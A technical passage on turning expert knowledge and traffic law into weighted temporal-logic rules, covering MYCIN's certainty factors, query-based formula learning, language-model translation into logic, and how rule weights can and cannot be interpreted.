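| 1.5 s | 10 m/s² | 56 m |

A car 30 m behind another satisfies the rule in the first two rows and violates it in the last two. The legal test determines the form of the equation, but an engineer has to choose the reaction time and the braking strengths.

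Rizaldi and colleagues distinguish writing a rule in logic, which they call "codification", from giving its terms a concrete meaning, which they call "concretisation" and find harder. Their example is the law on overtaking, which forbids drivers from endangering a following road user while changing to the left lane and from obstructing the road user they have overtaken. Their formulas express both prohibitions as the same requirement to keep a safe distance to the vehicle behind. This follows their legal analysis, but someone who saw only the formulas could not tell that the law uses two different words.

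Each team also checked a different part of its work. Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to show that their monitoring code matches their definitions, but such a proof can't show that the definitions match the law. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. If a recorded driver breaks a formula, either the driver was careless or the engineer chose too strict a threshold, and one can't tell which from the recording alone.

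Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. Writing a rule as a formula removes that flexibility, so even a faithful formula adds decisions that the legislators chose not to make.

### Interviewing specialists

The classic example of rules obtained by interview is MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. Infectious disease specialists talked through cases with the programmers, who turned the specialists' reasoning into several hundred if-then rules. When a specialist disagreed with the program's conclusion, the team could trace that conclusion to the rules that produced it and correct them.

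Under one rule, an organism is probably a streptococcus if it is gram-positive (it keeps a particular stain), is round, and grows in chains. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.7. The programmers got such numbers by asking physicians to rate their certainty in the conclusion from 1 to 10.

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who published the scheme in 1975, explained why they did not treat the 0.7 as a probability. If it were one, the same evidence would imply a probability of 0.3 that the organism was something else. The specialist accepted the first number and rejected the second, because in his view the findings supported streptococcus and gave no evidence against it. The certainty factor therefore measures how much the evidence changes a belief. For supporting evidence, it is

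(probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

J. Barclay Adams showed in 1976 that ranking diseases by certainty factor can reverse their order by probability. Evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% has a certainty factor of 0.5, while evidence that raises another from 20% to 80% has a factor of 0.75, although the first disease is still more likely. A physician who is asked "how certain are you?" may well give the final probability, but the program treats the answer as a change in probability, so the number could mean something different in the model from what the physician meant.

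If a MYCIN rule had several conditions joined by "and", the program used the lowest of their certainty factors, much as STL takes a minimum. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor was x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

William Clancey and Gregory Cooper later tested how much the exact certainty factors in the rules mattered by rounding them to coarser scales and rerunning ten cases. With only four values, roughly 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, five of the ten cases still had the same list of likely organisms and the same treatment. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment stayed the same in seven. A drug often works against several organisms, so the list can change without affecting the choice of drug.

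Rough numbers were therefore good enough for most treatment decisions, which is reassuring for anyone who has to ask experts for them. But the physicians' numbers could not have been recovered from the prescriptions alone, because many different sets of certainty factors led to the same prescriptions.

### Asking about examples

People who can't write a rule may still recognise when someone breaks it. A program can therefore show them examples and work out the formula from their answers. In a membership query, the program shows one behaviour, such as a car passing 1.8 m from a pedestrian at 5 m/s, and asks whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the program shows its current formula and asks whether it is exactly what the person means. If not, the person has to supply a behaviour that the formula misclassifies.

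The second kind of question, an equivalence query, is much harder to answer because someone has to understand a formula, which people often misread, and then find its flaw. Linard and Tůmová used both kinds in 2020 to learn STL formulas, and answered the equivalence queries by computing a distance to the target formula. That computation requires knowing the target formula, which isn't available when the rule exists only in an expert's mind.

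Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use no equivalence queries. Their program keeps a list of all the formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the answers so far. It looks for a behaviour that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks the person to judge it. Roy and Huang use LTLf, a logic that describes finite sequences of events and has no measured quantities.

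Their example is a delivery robot. The user wants every pickup to be followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between, but can't write this in logic. The user first accepts a sequence in which a pickup comes before a delivery and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. The program then asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The program uses this hint to decide which formulas to search first. A later round goes as follows:

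1. The program's current formula requires a delivery at some step after every pickup. A rival formula also forbids a second pickup before the delivery.
2. The program finds a sequence that separates them: pickup, pickup, delivery. The current formula allows it, because a delivery follows both pickups, and the rival does not.
3. The user rejects the sequence.
4. The program discards the current formula, along with every other formula that allows the sequence, and continues with the rival.

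If no sequence separates two formulas, they are equivalent, and the program drops one without requiring a judgement. This run needed 16 judgements, including the first two, and would have needed 20 without the hint.

In the experiments, a simulated user who always answered correctly replaced the person. The program had to find 36 formulas, some over arbitrary sequences and some in small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi service. When it compared its current formula with every remaining candidate, it found the right meaning in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 judgements for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, even though the list of candidates could contain millions of formulas.

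A shortcut that compared only three rival formulas per round was much less reliable in the simulated worlds, succeeding in 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order of comparison. Testing the resulting formulas on 60 random behaviours caught only 3 of the 135 wrong ones. The undetected ones misclassified at most 0.2% of random behaviours. Checking a risk model's rules against ordinary recordings could miss similar errors, because a rule about emergencies may be wrong only in situations that almost never appear in those recordings.

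Correct plain-language hints reduced the number of judgements by at most 16%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, but when it used them to rule formulas out, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

Real experts will also misjudge some examples. The program permanently discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake can eliminate the right formula. Roy and Huang leave human users and unreliable answers to future work.

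Questions about examples could also locate a threshold. If the smallest acceptable gap is between 0 and 8 m, asking about the midpoint of the remaining range each time would locate it to within 0.25 m in five questions, provided the expert answers consistently. But these questions can't reveal weights. Under any sound definition, a formula accepts the same drives whatever its weights are, so two experts who use the same formula with opposite weights would give identical answers. Learning weights requires a different kind of question, such as which of two acceptable drives is better.

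### Translating plain language

An engineer can give a language model a rule in the expert's own words, usually with some worked examples, and the model returns a formula. Researchers have also tried this with traffic law. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists TR2MTL, a framework that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

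Models vary widely in how accurately they translate English into formal logic. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and had it translate English sentences into STL and into linear temporal logic, which they tested without time windows. They counted a translation as wrong if its meaning differed from that of the benchmark's reference formula, and 48% were wrong. The error rate was about 15% for a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically for a logic of spatial relations, and about 2% for an older T5 model trained for temporal logic. These models did not all translate into the same language, so their error rates can't be used to rank them. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than GPT-5.2.

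The errors can be hard to spot. One sentence in the benchmark said that if a first condition held, a second must hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. In the reference formula, the 3 to 12 units start whenever the first condition occurs, but GPT-5.2 counted them from the start of the recording. If the rule were about pedestrians stepping into the road, GPT-5.2's version would not apply to anyone who stepped out 20 seconds into the drive.

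Wang and colleagues therefore added a step that withholds doubtful translations. For the first score, a language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original sentence. For the second, the translator repeats the task five times, and the program checks how many of the formulas mean the same thing. The program then averages the two scores, with a higher average meaning a more doubtful translation, and returns the formula only if the average is below a cutoff.

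The cutoff depends on a risk budget, which is the largest acceptable share of all sentences for which the program returns a wrong formula. To set it, the program scores n translations that are already known to be right or wrong. It then picks the most lenient cutoff that satisfies

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget

With 200 known translations and a budget of 10%, the cutoff may let through at most 19 wrong translations. If even the strictest cutoff lets through too many, the program withholds all translations.

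Wang and colleagues tested the method for STL with 18 combinations of difficulty level and budget. It stayed within budget on average in all 18, allowing for sampling error, though in one it did so by returning nothing. A standard method that used the same scores but a different cutoff rule exceeded the budget in 13.

Withheld sentences count as harmless, so with a budget of 10%, more than 10% of the returned formulas can be wrong. With GPT-5.2 and STL, the program returned 34.7% of translations at that budget. If it used the whole budget, about 29% of the returned formulas would be wrong. It did much better with the LLaMA model on the hardest spatial sentences, where withholding about 23% of translations lowered the share of wrong formulas among those returned from 31% to about 11%.

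The guarantee also assumes that new sentences resemble those used to set the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues set the cutoff on sentences of one difficulty level and tested it on another, the method returned a wrong formula for between 10.9% and 15.1% of sentences, above the 10% limit. A filter for unusual sentences brought four of the six cases back within the limit.

These tests leave out the hardest part of codifying traffic law, which is deciding what vague phrases mean. The STL sentences use placeholders instead of predicates and state the time windows in numbers. If an expert writes "keep a safe distance", a language model can suggest a number, but that number doesn't come from the expert.

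### Which parts experts supply

The motorway rules show a consistent split. The legal sources are rich in content and exceptions but leave many of the quantities open.

| Rule | Content and exceptions | Still to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | No collision even if vehicles ahead suddenly stop; extra time after another vehicle cuts in | Reaction time, braking strengths, length of the extra time |
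| Unnecessary braking | No abrupt braking without a reason; braking is allowed if the vehicle ahead is too close | How strong "abrupt" braking is |
| Driving faster than traffic on the left | Forbidden, except slightly faster past slow or queuing traffic, across a broad lane marking, or on an access ramp beside free-flowing traffic | How much faster "slightly" is |
| Emergency lane | In congestion, vehicles in the leftmost lane keep left and all others keep right | How wide a "broad enough" motorway is |

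*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) offers a reason for this split. People have to be able to apply traffic rules reliably. Drivers can see who is on their left but can't measure a speed difference of 3 m/s, so the rules depend on road layout and vehicle positions rather than on accurate comparisons of speed.

Engineers sometimes choose the measured quantity as well as the threshold. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) defines dangerous traffic situations using a safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars. It notes that other measures, such as time to collision, could replace this distance in the formulas. The choice can change whether a situation counts as dangerous. If one car follows another at the same speed, the gap stays constant, so the time to collision is infinite even at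 a gap of 5 m. But at 30 m/s, the safe-distance equation above requires at least 12 m in every row of the table.

The choice of logic can also limit which rules a model includes. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared earlier attempts to formalise traffic law and found that work in STL covered basics such as speed limits, staying in lane and safe distance, but not more elaborate rules, such as those for overtaking or merging. A model restricted to rules that are easy to measure would have no weight for the others, however important an expert thinks they are.

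Complex specifications are often too difficult for non-experts to provide, so Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, have a robot infer its task from demonstrations. The learning program takes safety constraints as input and ensures that the learned task always complies with them. It uses the demonstrations to estimate preferences between safe ways of doing the task, expressed as probabilities. Unlike the constraints, these preferences are an interpretation of what people did.

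None of the codification, query or translation projects asked anyone to assign weights to rules. MYCIN's physicians attached numbers to rules, but they did so to show the strength of the evidence, not which rule should come first. Engineers can ask experts for weights directly, but they need to check the answers against the experts' judgements.

### When experts disagree

Experts in the same field can disagree even about individual cases. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations as acceptable. For five infectious-disease experts on the Stanford faculty, the figure ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%, so the specialists often rejected other specialists' prescriptions. A program built from one group's rules would reproduce that group's views,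 and its certainty factors would not show that other specialists disagreed.

Disagreement also appears in the data used to test translators. Wang and colleagues found 114 sentences in their benchmark that were each paired with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that always gives the same answer to the same sentence will fail to match at least one formula for each of these sentences, however well it translates. Its error rate therefore includes errors caused by conflicts in the benchmark.

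In law, courts and commentaries can settle which reading applies, and the formula then contains that reading but not the argument for it. Most other fields have no such authority, so engineers must combine the experts' answers themselves. Suppose one expert requires a gap of 2 m at a crosswalk and another requires 4 m. Averaging gives 3 m, which neither expert proposed. Drive B from the crosswalk example would satisfy the averaged rule but violate the second expert's. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the stricter 4 m rule, while joining them with "or" gives the looser 2 m rule.

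Averaging is even more misleading for weights. If one expert weights the gap rule over the speed rule by 4 to 1 and another does the opposite, their average gives both rules the same weight. The experts would then appear to consider the rules equally important, when each strongly favors one of them. A rulebook can avoid this by leaving the two rules unranked, but readers then can't tell whether the experts disagreed or nobody asked them.

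Learning from examples has a similar problem, because Roy and Huang's method assumes that all the answers come from one person with one rule in mind. If two experts judge the same sequence differently, the conflict is obvious because no formula fits both answers. But when they judge different sequences, the program may find a formula that fits every answer and that neither expert would accept.

Engineers can avoid this by learning a separate formula from each expert. They could then run the search for distinguishing sequences on the two formulas. The search would either show that the formulas mean the same thing or produce a behaviour that one allows and the other forbids. The two experts could discuss that behaviour without having to read either formula.

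## What the mathematics allows a weight to mean

Even with the right rules and plenty of data, the way a model computes its score limits what anyone can conclude from its weights. Drives A and B at the crosswalk are enough to show most of these limits. Both drives keep both rules. A has margins of 3 m on the gap and 1 m/s on speed, and B has margins of 1.5 m and 3 m/s. With a gap weight g and a speed weight s, the plain product definition gives

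score of A = min(3g, 1s)

score of B = min(1.5g, 3s)

The calculations below use this definition unless they mention another.

### Scale and nesting

With g = 2 and s = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 3. With g = 20 and s = 10, they score 10 and 30. In their 2024 paper on personalised driving, Karagulle and colleagues prove that, for any formula, multiplying all the weights on the outermost weighted operator by the same positive constant multiplies every score by that constant. The rankings therefore stay the same, and only a weight's ratio to other weights can carry information.

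Nested formulas have more of this freedom. A predicate's margin may pass through several operators on its way to the score, and each operator multiplies it by a weight. Only the product of those weights affects the result. In their 2026 paper on ranking, Karagulle and colleagues call this product the base weight of the predicate at that moment. Suppose an engineer groups the gap and speed rules as a safety pair and then joins the pair with a comfort rule, "braking ≤ 5 m/s²". These two sets of weights give every possible drive the same score:

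| | Safety pair | Gap, within the pair | Speed, within the pair | Braking | Base weights (gap, speed, braking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Set 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

Someone who read only the top-level weights would find safety weighted four times as heavily as comfort in set 1 and half as heavily in set 2, although the two models are identical.

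The 2024 paper also contains a remedy. The procedure starts at the bottom of the formula, divides each operator's weights by the largest of them, and multiplies the weight above by the same number. At the top, it divides by the largest weight and discards the factor. In the paper's example, a formula has weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on four moments and weights of 1 and 2 on two predicates. The weights on the moments become 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4, and those on the predicates become 0.5 and 1. Every score falls to a sixth of its old value, and the ranking stays the same. Karagulle and colleagues use this result to limit their search to weights between 0 and 1. Rescaling would also make published weights easier to compare.

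Without such a convention, the overall size of fitted weights partly reflects the fitting method. The gradient method in the same paper penalises weights that grow beyond their starting size, so different starting points can give different sizes. Scale does matter when a model treats choices as probabilistic. In a logistic model, a score difference of about 1.39 corresponds to choosing A over B 80% of the time. But the scale then describes how consistently the person chooses, not which rule they put first.

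Nesting can also impose an unintended pattern on the weights. In always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 8), the base weight at a given second is that second's weight times g for the gap rule and times s for the speed rule. The ratio between the two rules' base weights is therefore the same at every second, so a constant ratio in a fitted model may only reflect how an engineer arranged the brackets. An expert who worries about speed during the approach and about the gap at the crossing can't express that with this formula. Splitting it into always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2) and always[0, 5] (speed ≤ 8) keeps its logical meaning but gives each rule its own weight for every second.

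### Units

If an engineer records speed in km/h, the limit becomes 28.8 km/h, the top speeds become 25.2 and 18 km/h, and the speed margins become 3.6 and 10.8. With both weights at 1, A scores min(3, 3.6) = 3 and B scores min(1.5, 10.8) = 1.5. The ranking reverses even though the drives and rules are the same.

Switching speed from m/s to km/h while keeping the weights fixed has the same effect as multiplying the speed weight by 3.6. With the gap weight at 1, a speed weight of 1.8 in m/s and a speed weight of 0.5 in km/h describe the same model. Comparing the speed and gap weights directly would suggest that speed counts for more than the gap in m/s but less in km/h.

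Engineers who test control systems have known about this for years, because they use robustness to search for inputs that make a system break a rule. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call it the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Engine margins are in the thousands and speed margins are in the tens, so one can completely hide the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour turns the 4,000 into 240,000 and worsens the problem. Their solution is to search on one part of the formula at a time instead of combining the two margins. That works for finding faults, but a risk model needs a single score.

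Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that the robustness of a formula that mixes physical units has no direct physical interpretation, a limitation shared by standard STL. They suggest dividing each quantity by known operating bounds to remove the units. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example of why this helps. A system must keep its speed below 50 or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute. Its speed peaks at 5 and its engine at 1,000, so the margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness of the "or" is the larger of the two, 45. A speed margin can't exceed 50, so the system is about as far from breaking the rule as it can get, even though 45 looks small next to engine margins in the thousands.

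Normalising does not remove the choice of scale, because someone has to choose the bounds. Suppose speeds at the crosswalk range from 0 to 15 m/s. If gaps range from 0 to 10 m, the scaled margins are 0.3 and 0.07 for A and 0.15 and 0.2 for B, so B ranks first. If the engineer allows for gaps of up to 50 m, they become 0.06 and 0.07 for A and 0.03 and 0.2 for B, and A ranks first. The switch happens at a gap range of 22.5 m. Taking the bounds from the data is riskier still. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* scales each year's race data by its minimum and maximum, so a single unusual reading can change what a weight means. The bounds should be fixed before fitting and printed next to the weights. (People who state weights directly face a related difficulty, since a sensible weight depends on the range they have in mind.)

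The weighted geometric mean from Mehdipour and colleagues avoids the problem for some formulas. With equal weights, it gives A a score of √(3 × 1) ≈ 1.73 and B a score of √(1.5 × 3) ≈ 2.12. Switching to km/h multiplies both scores by √3.6, so B stays first. Changing units also preserves the ranking for any other formula that uses only "and" and "always", as long as the drives keep every rule. For drives that break a rule, the definition adds up the negative margins, so changing units can change the ranking again.

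The geometric mean also gives the weights a clearer meaning: their ratio is a trade-off rate, one of the two senses of priority. If the gap rule has twice the weight of the speed rule, a 1% increase in the gap margin makes up for a 2% decrease in the speed margin, for small changes. A weighted minimum has no such rate, because when speed sets the score, extra gap can't compensate for going faster. The ratio of its weights only specifies which margins count as equally tight. With g = 1 and s = 1.8, a speed margin of 1 m/s is as tight as a gap margin of 1.8 m.

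### Rules that never set the score

Suppose a person prefers A to B, and a program looks for a speed weight that explains the choice, with the gap weight fixed at 1.

| Speed weight | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| 100 | 3 | 1.5 | A |

The choice shows only that the speed weight exceeds 1.5. Each drive gets the same score with a weight of 3 as with a weight of 100, because from 3 upwards the gap rule is critical in both drives and the speed margins no longer affect the score. The weight is therefore not identifiable from this one choice.

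A rule that is never critical has an even less informative weight. Suppose both drivers braked gently, with 4 m/s² to spare on the comfort rule. With a speed weight of 3, any braking weight above 0.375 ranks A first. The person who chose A may think sudden braking is the worst thing a car can do at a crosswalk, but we can't tell from these drives. The fitting program then determines the weight. One method in the 2024 paper draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the set that best explains the choices, so a weight that doesn't affect any choice has whatever random value it was given in that set.

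Some weights have no effect, whatever their values. If a car satisfies "gap ≥ 6 or speed ≤ 3" by driving at 2 m/s with a gap of 4 m, the gap margin is negative and the speed margin is positive, so no positive gap weight can make the gap margin the larger one. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* removes such branches before fitting, in a step called structural pruning. Pruning finds only the parts whose sign differs from that of the whole formula, so it wouldn't detect that 3 and 100 are equivalent in the table above.

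*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) calls a formula "sensitive" if changing the robustness of any one predicate changes the robustness of the whole formula. Unlike a plain minimum, the geometric mean is sensitive for drives that keep every rule, so comparing two such drives usually gives information about all the weights at once. A ranks first under the geometric mean only if the gap rule's share of the total weight exceeds ln 3 / ln 6, or about 61%.

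Under the minimum, the result should be reported as a range. After one choice, the speed weight is known only to be above 1.5, so reporting it as 3.0 is more precise than the data support. With several weights, the values that fit form a region, which can be described by the lowest and highest value of each ratio. Reporting this takes little extra computation with random sampling, because the program has already tried 1,000 sets of weights and could report all those that explain the choices equally well.

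Better-chosen comparisons narrow the range of possible speed weights. The car keeps a 6 m gap and reaches 7.5 m/s in drive D, and keeps a 4.5 m gap and reaches 5 m/s in drive E. With a gap weight of 1 and a speed weight of s, D scores min(4, 0.5s) and E scores min(2.5, 3s), so D ranks first only if s exceeds 5. A person who chose A over B and then picks E has a speed weight between 1.5 and 5. The switching point is E's gap margin divided by D's speed margin, so an engineer can place it anywhere by choosing the drives. Three more questions, each with its switching point at the geometric midpoint of the remaining range, would bring the upper end to within about 16% of the lower end if the person answers consistently.

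*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) uses active learning, in which a program selects the questions as it goes, to learn driving preferences from fewer comparisons while still following traffic rules. Recorded driving doesn't allow this, because nobody can go back and put the driver in a more informative situation.

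### Which way a weight points

The two definitions rank A and B in opposite orders whether the gap rule or the speed rule has the larger weight. With speed weighted 3 to 1, the product definition gives A a score of min(3 × 1, 1 × 3) = 3 and B min(1.5 × 1, 3 × 3) = 1.5, so A, the faster drive, ranks first.

Under the normalised definition from Mehdipour and colleagues, A scores min(3 × 0.75, 1 × 0.25) = 0.25 and B scores min(1.5 × 0.75, 3 × 0.25) = 0.75. B, the slower drive, ranks first, as an expert who worries most about speed would expect.

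The reversal depends on the operator and on whether the drive keeps the rules. The table shows what happens when a rule's weight increases. The entries for "and" apply when the drive either keeps all the parts or breaks all of them.

| Operator | Drive | Product definition | Normalised definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| and, always | keeps every part | less likely to set the score | more likely |
| and, always | breaks every part | more likely | more likely |
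| or, eventually | keeps every part | more likely | more likely |
| or, eventually | breaks every part | less likely | more likely |

A larger product weight moves a margin further from zero, whether the margin is positive or negative. For drives that keep all the rules, the reciprocals of the weights are easier to interpret. If the gap rule has a weight of 1 and the speed rule a weight of 3, a car needs a gap margin of 3 m but a speed margin of only 1 m/s to reach a score of 3. The reciprocals, 1 and 1/3, are proportional to the margins that the model treats as equally comfortable. A small weight therefore means that the person wants plenty of room on that rule.

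Normalised weights give heavier rules more influence, but for satisfied rules this effect weakens with every rule an engineer adds. With two rules of weights 2 and 1, the multipliers for satisfied rules are 1/3 and 2/3, so the heavier rule's margin shrinks by half relative to the other. With ten rules, one of weight 2 and nine of weight 1, the multipliers are 9/11 and 10/11, so the heavier rule's margin shrinks by only 10% relative to the others. If the car breaks the rules, a weight of 2 doubles the relative size of a violation however many rules there are, so the weight can be read as "twice as important" only for violations.

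One might hope for a definition in which weights simply behave as people expect. Fagin and Wimmers (1997) studied how to add weights to any scoring rule and found a simple formula with three attractive properties. Equal weights give back the unweighted score, an item with zero weight drops out without affecting the result, and the result varies continuously. For two rules whose weights sum to 1, it is

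(larger weight − smaller weight) × margin of the heavier rule + 2 × smaller weight × minimum of the two margins

With a weight of 0.75 on speed, A scores 1 and B scores 2.25. With 0.75 on the gap, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. Both results match intuition. However, drive C breaks the gap rule by 0.5 m and has a speed margin of 3 m/s, so it scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25 when speed has the larger weight. The formula is not sound, because C gets a positive score despite breaking a rule.

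A sound score can't both vary continuously with the weights and ignore rules whose weight is zero. If the score is sound, drive C can't score above zero for any positive gap weight, however small. If the score is also continuous, it can't jump above zero when the gap weight reaches zero. But if a rule with zero weight is ignored, C should then get the positive score it earns on speed alone. So even a rule with a tiny weight matters in a sound model, because a car that breaks it still ranks below every car that keeps all the rules.

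*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* fits product weights to results from the Monza Grand Prix, using five rules joined by "and", and interprets each weight as the importance of its part. Among cars that started and finished, the order of importance is starting position, lap times, pit stops, time behind the car ahead, and laps completed. If that order runs from the largest weight to the smallest, the table suggests almost the opposite for cars that satisfy all five rules. Other things being equal, starting position would be the least likely to set the score. The order also depends on which cars are included. When non-starters and non-finishers are added, laps completed moves from last to second. Laps completed can hardly separate cars that all finished, so the weights describe the comparison group as well as the sport.

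A modeller can avoid the ambiguity by publishing a weight's effect next to its value. For example, "raising the speed weight by 10% moves these drives up and those drives down" means the same under every definition.

### Which rankings a formula can produce

Sometimes no weights fit an expert's preferences. Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable for a set of signals if every possible ranking of the signals without ties has some choice of weights that produces it. Their example has two rules, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, joined by "and", and four signals with margins (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The ranking depends only on the ratio of y's weight to x's weight.

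| Weight of y ÷ weight of x | Ranking of the signals, best first |
|---|---|
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Four signals can be ranked in 24 ways, but these weights can produce only six. The paper lists seven, but two, (3, 2, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1), occur only as ties at equal weights, and its list omits (3, 2, 4, 1). Taking the minimum favors balanced signals, and signals 1 and 4 are unbalanced in opposite directions, so an expert who prefers both to signals 2 and 3 cannot express that preference with any weights.

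Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" doesn't change its logical meaning, since "P or P" means P. But the new version can produce all 24 rankings, because each copy has its own weights. If x and y have weights of 8d and c/2 in one copy, and b/2 and 8a in the other, the four signals score exactly a, b, c and d, which can be any numbers between 1/4 and 1. Joining the copies with "and" adds nothing, because only the smaller of each rule's two weights then has any effect.

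The added flexibility makes the weights harder to interpret. Rule x now has one weight of up to 8 and another of up to 0.5, and neither is its priority. Each of the four weights now adjusts one signal separately.

The paper's test for rank-realizability works the same way. It checks whether some set of weights gives every signal a score of 1, with a different predicate or moment determining each score. Small changes to those weights can then rank the signals in any order. For drives A and B, weights of 2/3 on the gap and 1 on speed give both a score of 1. Speed determines A's score and the gap determines B's, so slightly increasing the speed weight puts A first, and slightly increasing the gap weight puts B first.

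Karagulle and colleagues applied the test to a version of Mehdipour and colleagues' robot task, which involves a choice between regions A and B. They generated twelve trajectories with random weights, and the test found no suitable solution. This doesn't prove that some ranking is impossible, because a formula can fail the test and still be rank-realizable. A complete check would require trying all 479,001,600 rankings of the twelve trajectories. They attribute the result to several nearly identical trajectories, which are hard to place in every order.

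They also define a formula's rank-capacity, the size of the largest set of signals for which it is rank-realizable. For the robot's formula, it is at least 45, the largest number for which their program finished within an hour. The formula can still fail the test on twelve real trajectories because the 45 signals need not be movements that a real robot could make. In another experiment, the lower bound on a formula's capacity rose from 6 to 12 when the formula was joined to one copy of itself, and to 24 with four copies in total. For a different formula, adding a copy with "or" made no difference, and they say it remains unclear when such rewriting helps.

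Readers should be more cautious about a good fit when the formula has high capacity. A formula that can produce every ranking of the drives in a dataset will fit a random ranking as perfectly as an expert's. Checking the weights on comparisons that weren't used for fitting gives better evidence. In one version of the Grand Prix experiment, without the lap-time rule and with non-finishers included, the fitted formula ordered 90% of pairs correctly in the races used for fitting but only 65% in the 2025 race.

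Soundness removes further rankings. If two of four drives keep the rules and two break them, at most 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 rankings are possible, because both drives that keep the rules must rank above both that break them. Drives with a robustness of zero always tie. Suppose an expert prefers a car that crosses the lane line to give a cyclist room over one that stays in lane and passes close by, and the formula forbids only the crossing. No weights can reproduce this preference. The 2024 method then looks for weights that satisfy as many of the other comparisons as possible. This is safe, but the published weights won't show that the expert disagreed with the formula. A report should list the comparisons that no weights can satisfy separately, since they often point to a missing rule or exception.

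### Thresholds and overlapping rules

When a model learns thresholds and weights together, several combinations can explain the same choice. With both weights at 1, a gap threshold above 2.5 m or a speed limit above 8.5 m/s also explains a person's preference for A over B. With a gap threshold of 3 m, A scores min(2, 1) = 1 and B scores min(0.5, 3) = 0.5. The person may want a wider gap, tolerate a higher speed, or find different margins equally tight, and we can't tell which from this choice alone.

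More comparisons would determine the ratio of the weights but not the thresholds. If the gap threshold rises to 2.5 m and the speed limit falls to 7.5 m/s, every drive's score drops by 0.5 and no ranking changes. Yet a car that leaves a 2.2 m gap satisfies the old rule but violates the new one. It makes sense to set the thresholds first, by asking which drives are acceptable, and then fit the weights to comparisons.

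Additive models have a similar problem when rules overlap. The earlier log-odds model had weights of 2 and 1 for breaking the gap and speed rules. If everyone in the recordings who broke one rule also broke the other, the data would determine only the sum of the weights, 3. Weights of 0 and 3, or even −1 and 4, would fit equally well, but a weight of −1 would imply that breaking the gap rule makes a drive safer.

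Fitting programs often settle such ties by penalizing large weights. A penalty on the squared weights would split the total evenly, at 1.5 each. If the engineer adds a third rule that people break in the same drives, such as a minimum time to reach the pedestrian, each weight falls to 1, so the gap rule loses a third of its weight although nobody's view of it has changed. An unweighted minimum doesn't have this problem, because repeating a rule doesn't change the minimum. In an additive model, it is safer to report one total for a group of overlapping rules, or to collect drives in which people break one rule without breaking the others.

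### Predicates that don't match their names

So far the predicates have been inequalities on a measured gap or speed, which anyone with the readings can check. Some models instead use a neural network to recognise the things the rules refer to, such as a pedestrian in a camera image. If the training data contain only the final decision, the model can learn to reach the right decision through the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

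A network can follow the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and always stop when it should, even if it labels every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light. Training on stopping decisions won't correct the labels, because the decisions are already right. Adding weights doesn't help, because the network can swap the weights along with the labels. A large weight next to "pedestrian" would then describe how the model treats red lights. The mistake may stay hidden until someone reuses the concept in a different rule, such as one about giving way to pedestrians at a green light.

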